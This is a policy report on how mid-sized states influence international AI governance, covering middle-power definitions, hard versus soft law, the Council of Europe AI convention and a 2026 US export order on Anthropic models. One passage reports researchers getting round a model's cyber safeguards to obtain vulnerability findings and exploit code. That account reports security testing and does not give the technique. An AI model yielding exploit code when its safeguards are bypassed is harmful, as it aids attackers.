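# How mid-sized states shape international AI governance: convening, norm-setting and binding rules

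## Which states are mid-sized in AI

International AI governance is the laws, standards, summits and agreements through which governments try to steer how companies build and use AI across borders. Nearly all the companies that build the most capable systems are American or Chinese, but much of the diplomacy happens elsewhere. Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in 2023, and later summits were held in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The host governments have written a great deal about AI but made fairly little of it binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China and found only 22 percent of the relevant provisions in binding law.

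Mid-sized states are usually called "middle powers", a term with no settled meaning. Depending on the definition, India may be too large to qualify, Kenya too poor, and Britain arguably too advanced in AI.

### The models and who builds them

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training, in which a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large body of data. Some models do only one job, such as screening photographs of the eye for diabetic damage. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products, so a single model may power a chatbot, a bank's fraud checks and a programming tool. The term "general-purpose AI model" came into law with the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which covers models that competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks".

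A frontier model is a model at or near the highest capability of its time, and a frontier developer is the company that trains it. Frontier models are general-purpose, but most general-purpose models are some way behind them in capability. Capability is hard to measure, so legislators often use compute instead, the number of calculations used in training. Senate Bill 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

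The training stage matters for governance because a model's capabilities carry over into every product built on it. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. Whether a model can produce them depends on its training data and safety tuning, but people may then produce them wherever the model is available. A government that has authority over only the businesses using the model can't intervene until after it has been trained.

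Very few governments have a frontier AI developer in their jurisdiction. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers in 2025, China had 15 percent and the rest of the world had 10 percent. The report also lists 59 "notable" models from American institutions that year, 35 from Chinese institutions and 13 from everyone else. Private firms produced 91 percent of notable models, so companies make many of the decisions about safeguards and release, even in the United States and China.

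"Notable" is a looser label than "frontier", so the count of 13 probably overstates how many frontier models the rest of the world produced. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites figures from South Korea's science ministry, which reports eight Korean models for 2025 alongside the same 59 and 35. If the two counts share a source, as the matching numbers suggest, only five of the 13 came from countries other than South Korea. Brookings rates the Korean models below the best American and Chinese ones. Other countries look unlikely to catch up by spending, because five American technology companies expect to put more than $700 billion into capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI.

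### Four meanings of "middle power"

The oldest approach ranks states by resources such as wealth, armed forces and population, and counts those in the middle as mid-sized. Schwab and colleagues built such a ranking to check the spread of their sample. It gives equal weight to six groups of indicators, including economic weight, defence and participation in international AI governance. France scores highest, at 8.15 out of 10, followed by the United Kingdom at 8.08, and Kenya scores lowest, at 3.42. States next to each other in the ranking are at most 0.55 points apart, so there is no natural cutoff for defining the class by resources. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, limits the class to the "most advanced economies" outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues object that this excludes Kenya and Nigeria, whose draft laws are among the most demanding in the sample, and Brazil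 and Chile, which are legislating ahead of several members of the G7 group of rich democracies.

Another tradition defines middle powers by their behaviour. Its classic statement is *Relocating Middle Powers* (1993), a study of Australia and Canada by Andrew Cooper, Richard Higgott and Kim Richard Nossal. On this view, a middle power mediates, builds coalitions, and concentrates its diplomacy on a few specialised subjects where it can be useful. Tran's *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) proposes a similar idea for AI, that of "technological swing states", which have real technical and political capacity but cannot impose rules on the whole system. They gain influence by positioning themselves between the great powers and keeping their options open. In Tran's account, South Korea delays and hedges, for instance by negotiating waivers from American export controls so that Samsung and SK Hynix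 could keep supplying their chip factories in China. Singapore works with rival powers on separate tasks and offers audits and certificates that each of them can trust. India used the 2023 G20 summit to shift the discussion of AI from precaution towards development.

These are good descriptions of what some states do, but defining mid-sized states by their behaviour would make it true by definition that they convene so much, which wouldn't explain why. It also wouldn't distinguish them from the great powers, which also convene. The United States convened Pax Silica, a supply-chain initiative with 24 signatories, and in July 2026 China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members.

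An even simpler definition relies on self-description, so that a middle power is any state whose government says it is one. In practice, commentators apply the label as freely as governments claim it. McElroy (2026), in *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI*, interpreted the Canadian prime minister Mark Carney's September visit to Europe as an exercise in middle-power thinking, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to help bring such states together. The label may indicate which states would join a coalition, but a government can drop it after an election without any change in the country's chips, laboratories or laws.

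Schwab and colleagues instead define the class by a state's position in AI. They use "AI middle-power" for a jurisdiction that currently hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. The rest of this report follows their definition closely, using "mid-sized state" for one that hosts no developer of the most capable AI models but has enough market, diplomatic or regulatory weight to affect the rules for those models.

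This definition is useful because it identifies a constraint these states share without assuming how they respond to it, such as by hosting a summit or passing a law. A government with no frontier developer at home can't send inspectors to the place where a model is trained. Requiring that a state have some weight also sets a minimum for the class, though a vague one. The United Nations panel cites a count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

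Schwab and colleagues sometimes overstate the constraint, as when they write that these jurisdictions cannot regulate at the point of model creation. The EU places duties on model providers wherever they are based, as a condition of selling in its market. A state with a small market would find that much harder, but only because it has less bargaining power.

Defining mid-sized states by position also leaves out hardware, which is probably the most serious omission. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures those chips. The UN panel gives both as examples of supply-chain steps where one provider holds 80 percent or more of the world market. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) separates countries that are deeply embedded in the frontier supply chain from those that are mainly exposed to its effects.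 The definition by position puts the Netherlands and Kenya in the same class, although the Netherlands has something that American developers need. The definition also leaves out whether a government has staff who understand the technology. According to the UN panel, most advanced economies do not have enough of them.

### Hard cases

The United Kingdom is the hardest of these states to classify as mid-sized. Schwab and colleagues ask where a developer has its headquarters, and Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, has its in London. The data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also list Gemini 3 Pro under the United Kingdom. Taken literally, the criterion might well exclude Britain. The best reason to include it is that DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's American parent company, which has the final say over DeepMind's budget and releases.

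That reason is not conclusive, because British law reaches the people and offices in London. The British government could use it to exert leverage over a frontier laboratory, which the French and Indian governments cannot do. So far it has not done so. None of the binding British provisions that Schwab and colleagues found imposes a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. Counting Britain as mid-sized means giving more weight to who owns the laboratory than to where it is, and someone who weighs these differently will produce a different list.

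France and Canada each have a domestic company that trains and releases general-purpose models, Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada, so both governments have a model developer to regulate. Schwab and colleagues still count both countries as mid-sized because outside estimates put the two companies' training runs below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

That test has become less reliable in a few months, because a company can be at the frontier with models below the compute threshold, and published compute estimates can be far off. In December 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, disclosed that most of the models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that, according to the company, outsiders had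 generally overestimated its compute, and that Anthropic had been recommending a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June.

France and Canada still look mid-sized, but the case for this has to rest on what their models can do. The UN panel's finding that American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models supports it better than any count of operations. Brookings adds that Mistral is small and relies increasingly on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers. If a French or Canadian company reached the frontier, its home country would rightly stop counting as mid-sized, because the term is defined by a state's position.

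India is mid-sized only in this narrow sense. It has the world's largest population and the highest defence score in Schwab and colleagues' ranking, but it hosts no frontier developer. Tran describes it as a leader in software services and engineering talent that does not dominate advanced hardware or frontier models. Grouping India with Singapore will seem odd to a student of military power. It also hides a difference that matters here, since access to India's market is worth far more to a developer than access to Singapore's.

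The United Arab Emirates is a doubtful case for the opposite reason. It has a small population and a lot of capital, and it scores 6.51 in the ranking for economic weight but 1.07 for participation in international AI governance. It qualifies as mid-sized mainly because of its capital and market, and its conference diplomacy adds little.

Norway, which is not among the twenty jurisdictions, is close to the reverse case. It has no frontier developer and a small market, and it adopts much of the EU's single-market law without a vote on it. But it has a diplomatic record, including the initiative that led to the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. That seems enough to count it as mid-sized, though this kind of influence may matter more for weapons than for commercial models.

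Kenya has the weakest claim to mid-sized status on resources and would fail any test of economic advancement. Schwab and colleagues include it because of its regulatory activity, above all a 2026 AI bill that would place demanding duties on providers. The bill is still in committee, so for now Kenya's inclusion rests on the rules it may adopt and the chance that its neighbours will copy them.

The European Union is a market and a legislator but not a state. Schwab and colleagues map it as their twentieth jurisdiction, and Brookings counts "Europe" as a middle power alongside Japan and South Korea. Treating the Union as a mid-sized state would blur the comparison, because it has legislated for general-purpose models on a scale that no single member has tried. It makes more sense as a benchmark, alongside the United States. Member states can still convene summits themselves, as France did when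 the G7 leaders met AI executives at Évian in 2026, but the binding rules on general-purpose models in France come from the Union.

### What such states can do

A mid-sized state has four main ways to influence how others build and use frontier models. It can convene states, companies and experts, deciding whom to invite and writing the agenda and draft text. It can set norms by getting others to accept a standard of conduct as what responsible states or companies do, whether or not any law requires it. It can form a coalition with other states to coordinate positions or rules on one issue, with or without creating an organisation. Or it can legislate to bind the companies and people within its jurisdiction.

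## Hard law and soft law

States that meet at a summit or form a coalition still have to decide what kind of text to write. They can issue a declaration, draft a code for companies to sign or negotiate a treaty, and each can pass statutes at home. Lawyers often divide such texts into binding and non-binding ones. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) proposed a finer scheme with three separate features of legal form, which helps explain how a treaty on AI can be binding and still change very little.

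### Obligation, precision and delegation

Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds a state, so that other states can bring legal claims if that state breaks it. Precision is how clearly the rule specifies the conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation is how much authority states give to a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes. Each can vary independently of the others. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is high on all three. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority.

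Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who developed the scheme with three others, used it to define hard law as precise, binding obligations that a third party has authority to interpret and implement. A text that is weak in any of these respects is soft law. Some legal scholars reject a scale because a judge has to treat a text as either binding or not. Shaffer and Pollack (2010) reply in *Hard vs. Soft Law* that negotiators, unlike judges, can make a commitment more or less binding as they draft it. The scale is more useful than a binary distinction for understanding why governments write the texts they do.

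Drafters can weaken an obligation in many ways while keeping the form of a treaty. The UN climate convention requires its parties to act on greenhouse gases only after considering their own development priorities. Members of the International Monetary Fund promise to "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies. Most arms control treaties let a party leave if it judges for itself that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

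The effect of vague wording depends on who interprets it. American antitrust law prohibits "conspiracies in restraint of trade", an imprecise phrase that courts have defined through detailed precedent. Abbott and colleagues therefore treat many vague rules as practically equal to precise ones when a court or other body has strong authority to interpret them. Where nobody has that authority, governments interpret the rules for themselves, usually in their own favour.

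The table below grades four AI texts on this scale: the declaration from the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, the voluntary code of conduct that the G7's Hiroshima process produced for AI developers the same year, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The grades are rough, and the Hiroshima code could reasonably be a step higher or lower on precision.

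| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | None | Low: shared concerns and an intention to cooperate | None |
| Hiroshima code | None: companies volunteer | Moderate: a list of actions, with methods left open | Low: the OECD collects companies' reports but cannot rule on them |
| Council of Europe convention | High in form, with wide exceptions; not yet in force | Low: mostly general principles | Low: a conference of the parties discusses national reports |
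| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | High | Moderate: specific duties alongside open terms such as "systemic risk" | High: the European Commission can investigate and fine, and courts can review its decisions |

The AI Act resembles American antitrust law in that its vaguer terms can become more precise as they are applied. The Council of Europe's AI convention is closest to the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which Abbott and colleagues grade as high on obligation and low on precision and delegation. The AI convention is soft law by Abbott and Snidal's definition, although the Council of Europe (2026) correctly describes it as a legally binding treaty.

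### Binding texts and strong texts

None of the three dimensions measures how much a rule demands. Abbott and colleagues left this out on purpose, since a non-binding declaration can have the same content as a treaty. A more precise rule isn't necessarily stricter, either. In their example, drivers normally travel at 50 miles an hour. A sign telling them to drive slowly may bring them down to 40, while a speed limit of 55 won't affect them.

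The Bletchley Declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from general-purpose AI (quoted in Natorski, 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*), but it imposes no duties, so companies do not have to do anything differently.

National AI rules show a similar mismatch. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. The definitions are mostly in guidance and strategy documents, where they have the least legal effect. A government can therefore have many binding laws that apply to AI and a good definition of a general-purpose model, but no binding rule that uses the definition.

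A non-binding text can also have more influence than its legal status suggests. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which was explicitly not a treaty, the Soviet Union and Western states accepted principles on security and human rights. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague nevertheless formed groups to monitor their governments' compliance with it. Abbott and colleagues note that non-binding declarations can shape expectations of proper conduct over time and lead to harder agreements.

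Compliance is different from effectiveness, a distinction Shaffer and Pollack take from the legal scholar Kal Raustiala. A state complies when its behaviour matches a rule, for whatever reason. A rule is effective when it changes the state's behaviour. A government could comply perfectly with an AI treaty that requires only what its companies already do, and the treaty would have achieved nothing. A government could also fall short of a demanding treaty but still change its conduct a great deal because of it.

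### Why governments choose one or the other

Hard law's main attraction is that it makes promises credible. In Abbott and Snidal's account, which Shaffer and Pollack summarise, a state that breaks a binding commitment risks legal sanctions and damage to its reputation. If it has passed domestic laws to carry out the treaty, its own citizens and companies may sue over a breach. A body with authority to interpret the treaty can also deal with cases that the drafters didn't foresee. States tend to want these features when cooperation is valuable and cheating is tempting.

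Frontier AI seems to fit that description. Safety testing takes time and money, and a government may hesitate to require it of its own developers if it suspects that a rival will let its developers skip the tests. A declaration does little to ease this suspicion, but a treaty with inspections might do more if states could agree on one.

Abbott and Snidal argue that hard law protects weaker states. In open bargaining the stronger side usually gets its way, whereas a court has to give reasons that apply to both sides. By this logic, mid-sized states should be the strongest supporters of binding AI law, since they have the least control over how American and Chinese companies train models. But most of what they have produced is soft law.

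States choose soft law partly because it is easier to adopt. Governments bargain longer and harder over wording that will bind them, and many then need their parliaments to ratify the result. Binding rules also take away some of a state's control over its own decisions, a loss that Abbott and Snidal call "sovereignty costs". These costs are highest in areas close to national security, and governments now use AI in intelligence and weapons.

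Uncertainty is another reason. The facts about AI change quickly, and soft commitments are easier to revise when they do. For example, a treaty that set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would now miss some frontier models, judging by what Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 about its training runs. An amendment procedure could correct this, though probably not within a year.

Soft law also makes compromise easier between states of unequal power. The weaker states bring the powerful one into negotiations and get a text they can cite later, while the powerful one keeps most of its freedom. Companies can't be parties to a treaty, but they can take part directly in soft law, which is useful when a handful of them make the decisions about training and release. Natorski finds, however, that governments still have the deciding role in setting agendas and negotiating AI texts, even in forums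 that include companies and campaigners.

Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, add an explanation based on the losses that punishment causes. When a court fines a company, the public gains what the company loses. Punishments between states, such as raising tariffs, usually leave both sides worse off. Harder law deters more violations, but each remaining violation leads to greater losses for everyone. States may reasonably choose soft law when they expect those losses to exceed the benefit of extra deterrence. For example, if a treaty relied on the Netherlands to withhold chip-making machines from a violator, the Netherlands would also lose sales of one of its most important exports.

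Shaffer and Pollack object that all these accounts neglect power by treating legal form as something governments choose. They expect states to pursue harder law when they are sure of their interests and can get enough other states to agree, and to settle for soft law otherwise. When powerful states disagree, each may promote texts in whichever forum favours it, and some of those texts serve to undermine existing rules. A government that dislikes the EU's AI rules could, for instance, promote a looser voluntary code elsewhere and present it as the international standard.

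If mid-sized states write soft law because AI's risks are uncertain, their rules should harden as scientists learn to measure those risks. Better science won't help much by itself if these states write soft law because they cannot get the United States and China to accept anything harder. That resistance seems to be the better explanation for soft rules on training frontier models, since few developers are within these states' reach. Uncertainty probably explains more of their caution at home, where they don't need anyone else's permission to bind businesses that use AI.

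### Participation and depth

Participation is how many of the relevant actors an agreement covers. Depth is how far the agreement makes them depart from what they would have done without it. This definition of depth comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), who argued against scholars they called the managerial school in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*

Scholars of the managerial school, among them Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, observed that states mostly comply with their treaties, although hardly anyone punishes violations. They concluded that most breaches come from unclear wording, weak administration or changed circumstances. They recommended clearer procedures, technical help and more transparency, and thought sanctions too costly and too political to be of much use.

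Downs and colleagues accepted that states mostly comply with treaties, but not the conclusion drawn from it. They compared that reasoning to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may still play cleanly because it has switched to easier music. Similarly, states may comply so well because they choose treaties that require little of them. A high compliance rate can't show that they would comply with a demanding treaty that nobody enforced.

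In one model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. Each would gain if both cut tariffs, but each would gain even more by cheating while the other kept its promise. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if either country can answer cheating with two periods of high tariffs. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. Even permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

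The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but the general result is a problem for mid-sized states, because a deep AI treaty would need some way to penalize the United States or China for violations, and few other countries have one. The managerial school itself pointed out that only major powers can impose sanctions on their own. Mid-sized states may still be able to help with transparency, for example by testing models and publishing the results, which can make violations harder to hide.

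The economist Scott Barrett studied the related problem of how many countries will join a treaty. No world government can force a state to keep a treaty, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning each member must do better by staying than by leaving. Members can try to deter departures by threatening to reduce their own efforts in response. But when cooperation is very valuable, carrying out that threat would hurt them badly too, so a country considering departure may not believe it. That country can then leave, stop contributing and still benefit from the others' efforts.

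Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) proves for one family of models that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation. What counts as small depends on the problem. In some cases three countries are too many, and in others 200 are few enough. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* summarises Barrett's earlier work as a prediction that environmental agreements will be either "broad but shallow, or deep but narrow", and finds that climate negotiations have confirmed it.

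A shallow agreement can be better than a deep one. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models countries that agree to cooperate only in part. In its model, broad, shallow and short-lived agreements leave every country better off than narrow, deep and long-lived ones. Such an agreement can do some good even if each member contributes little, because so many contribute.

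The comparison with climate has a limit, though. Greenhouse gases come from almost every country, so a climate treaty needs a great many members. Frontier AI development is concentrated in the United States and China. A treaty on how companies build frontier models would cover nearly all of that development if only those two countries joined, but very little if the other 190 or so states joined without them.

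### A toy calculation

A toy calculation with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off between participation and depth. In this calculation, a rule's effect is the share of frontier development it covers multiplied by its strength. Strength ranges from 0, if the rule changes nothing, to 1, if it changes developers' conduct as much as any rule could.

Suppose mid-sized states agree on a demanding treaty without the United States and China. If the treaty covers 10 percent of frontier development and has a strength of 0.8, its effect, measured as coverage times strength, is 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08. A shallow declaration that covers every developer with a strength of 0.1 has a slightly larger effect, 1 × 0.1 = 0.10.

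The gap is too small to show which instrument has more effect. The demanding treaty would have more effect than the declaration if it covered more than 12.5 percent of frontier development. The United Nations panel's figures for computing power and notable models outside the United States and China are close to that threshold, but the share of true frontier development is probably much lower. At 2 percent, the treaty's effect falls to 0.016. However, the declaration's strength of 0.1 may also be too high, since governments signed it because it required nothing new.

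Market access affects how much frontier development a binding rule covers. A jurisdiction with a large market could apply a rule with a strength of 0.4 to every developer selling there, wherever the developer is based. If the companies behind 60 percent of frontier development comply, the rule's effect is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. The rule has a greater effect than the declaration if it covers more than a quarter of frontier development. But coverage could drop almost to zero if companies leave the market or change only the version they sell there. A small country is much more exposed to this risk than the EU is.

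If the United States accounts for 75 percent of frontier development, in line with its share of computing power, a fairly mild American law with a strength of 0.2 would have an effect of 0.15. This is almost twice the effect of the demanding treaty among everyone else.

This model leaves out a lot. It treats coverage and strength as independent, but Downs and Barrett both give reasons to think that stronger rules drive members away. It assumes that half the coverage gives half the benefit, which may be badly wrong for catastrophic risks, since a single developer outside the rules could cause a disaster. It also omits companies that would move their work to escape a strict rule.

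The calculation also leaves out change over time. States can later strengthen a treaty that demands little, and a treaty with few members can gain more or create a stigma that affects states outside it, as supporters of the landmine treaty say it has done. Finally, the calculation counts only the development of frontier models. A treaty among mid-sized states could do much more about the use of AI by their own police forces, schools and welfare offices, because it would cover all of them.

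### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the European Union, promotes human rights and democracy. Its ministers adopted a framework convention on AI in May 2024 to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the first states signed it that September. The treaty is the most serious attempt so far to bind many countries to international rules on AI.

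The Council of Europe's 46 members, the EU and 11 non-members negotiated the treaty, with companies, academics and civil society groups as observers, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The non-members included the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan. Schwab and colleagues point out that five of the 11 were Latin American and none was African. No state from South Asia, Southeast Asia or continental East Asia took part, so China, India, Singapore and South Korea were absent.

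US participation in the negotiations affected what the treaty covers. American negotiators wanted firm duties for public authorities only, and to let each government decide how to deal with companies. The European Commission wanted companies covered as well. The compromise applies the treaty's principles to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other companies, each party must "address" the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, either by applying the principles directly or by taking "other appropriate measures".

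That choice lets parties take on quite different commitments under the same treaty. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the Dutch government's register page for the treaty, lists the parties' declarations. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles to private actors, while Ukraine has opted for other appropriate measures. The EU will apply the principles to companies through its AI Act. If the United States joined, it could plausibly claim that voluntary commitments by its developers were an appropriate measure.

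The exceptions for security are even wider. A party doesn't have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law. The convention doesn't cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. This last exception matters most for frontier models, because it leaves much of the training stage outside the convention.

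Monitoring under the treaty is light. Each party must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically afterwards, and must provide for domestic oversight. The conference can discuss the reports and make recommendations, but it can't fine a company, inspect a laboratory or order a government to change its law. States are to settle disagreements about the treaty's meaning by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

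In late October 2026 the Dutch register listed 21 signatories to the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence: 15 members of the Council of Europe, the EU, and five of the 11 non-members that helped negotiate it (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay). Only the EU has ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had already consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

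The convention is therefore not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, followed by a waiting period of about three months. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member. Even if four more ratifications came in December 2026, the treaty would not take effect until April 2027.

No EU country has signed separately, so the three members will probably have to come from the 15 members that have, which include Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. These states could bring the treaty into force without the United States but haven't yet done so, which weakens the excuse that only the great powers are blocking binding law.

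In terms of depth, the EU's ratification adds little to the rules for companies, because the EU already had the Artificial Intelligence Act. When the convention was signed in 2024, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said, "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global", Eunews reported. So far only the EU has ratified it. The convention would add more in a country like Norway if it led to domestic duties that Norway would not otherwise have adopted.

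The negotiators gave up depth to gain participation, but participation is still limited. The United States signed under President Biden but has not ratified, so it has no duty to apply the treaty. In the toy calculation, a treaty that covers 10 percent of frontier development with a strength of 0.1 has an effect of 0.01. This suggests that the treaty will have little influence on how companies train frontier models, though it isn't a fair measure of the treaty as a whole, which is mainly about protecting human rights when governments and companies use AI.

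It may be too early to call the AI convention a failure. The Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime, which had the same ratification threshold, opened for signature in November 2001 and entered into force in July 2004, about 31 months later. The United States ratified it in 2006. The AI convention has been open for 27 months, so it is not unusually late.

Abbott and Snidal describe three ways states can strengthen an agreement: adding detail to a general framework, bringing new members into a small agreement, or turning a non-binding text into a binding one. The AI convention could follow either of the first two. The Council of Europe is also approaching companies without waiting for governments to ratify the convention. In October, it announced a cooperation agreement with Microsoft on human rights and AI (Council of Europe, 2026).

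The ozone treaties are the most encouraging precedent. The vague Vienna Convention of 1985 led within two years to the Montreal Protocol, which set precise and binding limits on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The United States, a leading producer of those chemicals, pushed for the protocol. A comparable protocol on frontier AI would need similar support from the country with most of the developers, and mid-sized signatories can't supply that support by ratifying the AI convention themselves.

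## Dependence on the United States and China

A mid-sized state that wants binding rules for frontier models has to consider how the United States or China might respond. Its dependence on another country is what it would lose if that country cut off access, which in AI can include the models its banks and hospitals use, the cloud services that run them and the chips in its own data centres. Its leverage is what it can withhold from others. A state can have much of both. South Korea, for example, buys American processors and models but sells memory chips that the American industry needs.

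Dependence makes legislation risky because a law on frontier developers mostly binds foreign companies. Those companies may leave the market, and their home government may see the law as an attack on its industry and respond with tariffs or limits on chip sales. Even a small chance of retaliation can deter a parliament if the possible loss is large enough. Until the summer of 2026, though, allied governments had never lost access to a leading American model.

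### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for cyberdefence. Organisations in more than 15 countries already had access to Mythos, including some in healthcare, power and water, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*.

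On the evening of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. The order cited national security but gave no specific details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reported that this was probably the first export control aimed at particular AI models instead of chips.

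The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor because every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government's letter offered no technical case to compare with this argument.

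According to InfoQ (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and return Fable to general release as soon as possible. On 26 June the US government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the reported technique and promised the government expanded early access to future models. When the controls ended, Anthropic and the government were still discussing when the other Mythos partners, including foreign ones, could regain access.

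The reaction abroad was mostly about buying and building alternatives. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the civil service would adopt a tool based on Mistral's models. He said France could not rely on the goodwill of partners who could cut off access (Bergen and Nussbaum, *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*).

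In *'Wake-up call'*, Rennolds (2026) collected responses from seven French, British and Dutch politicians. None called for new rules on frontier developers, and several wanted more support for domestic companies. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, complained that Britain had put safety ahead of opportunity and built "the brake". The cut-off may therefore have made regulation less attractive in these countries, even though it was not provoked by any foreign law.

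G7 leaders met at Évian three days after the order and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give allied countries or companies access to the most advanced American models. President Macron, the host, planned to push for European access and had discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen told the executives at the summit that European use of the best models was in both sides' interest. Techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI as they hash out* (2026) reported that she also praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly. The allies had a serious grievance, but they were asking for an exemption, which put them in a weak position to propose binding rules.

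### American policy

The US federal government opposes binding global rules on AI. When the United Nations brought all 193 member states together for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the United States took part only at working level. Its speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth, according to Brookings.

The US federal approach to frontier models is nominally voluntary. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and they work with the government to choose those partners.

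The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence for new models, but this limit applies only to that section. Ten days later, the government used its separate power over exports to block a model already on sale. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to only a small set of approved customers, at the government's request (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026).

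In August, leading developers agreed to a framework for carrying out the order, but the administration does not plan to publish the framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that it seems to cover only closed models, which users reach through the developer's own service. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", the terms that decide which models are covered. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". A foreign government can't easily plan around the framework, because it can't see which models are covered or who qualifies for early access.

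The United States has also organised its partners' supply chains. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and other things AI needs. Ten partners, including Germany, the Netherlands, Chile, Kazakhstan and the EU, joined at its second summit, in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. France had initially opposed the EU's participation. The founding declaration is not binding, and critics also call the group unfocused and object to the absence of Canada and Mexico, Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. But Bean thinks it is better placed than other groups of its kind.

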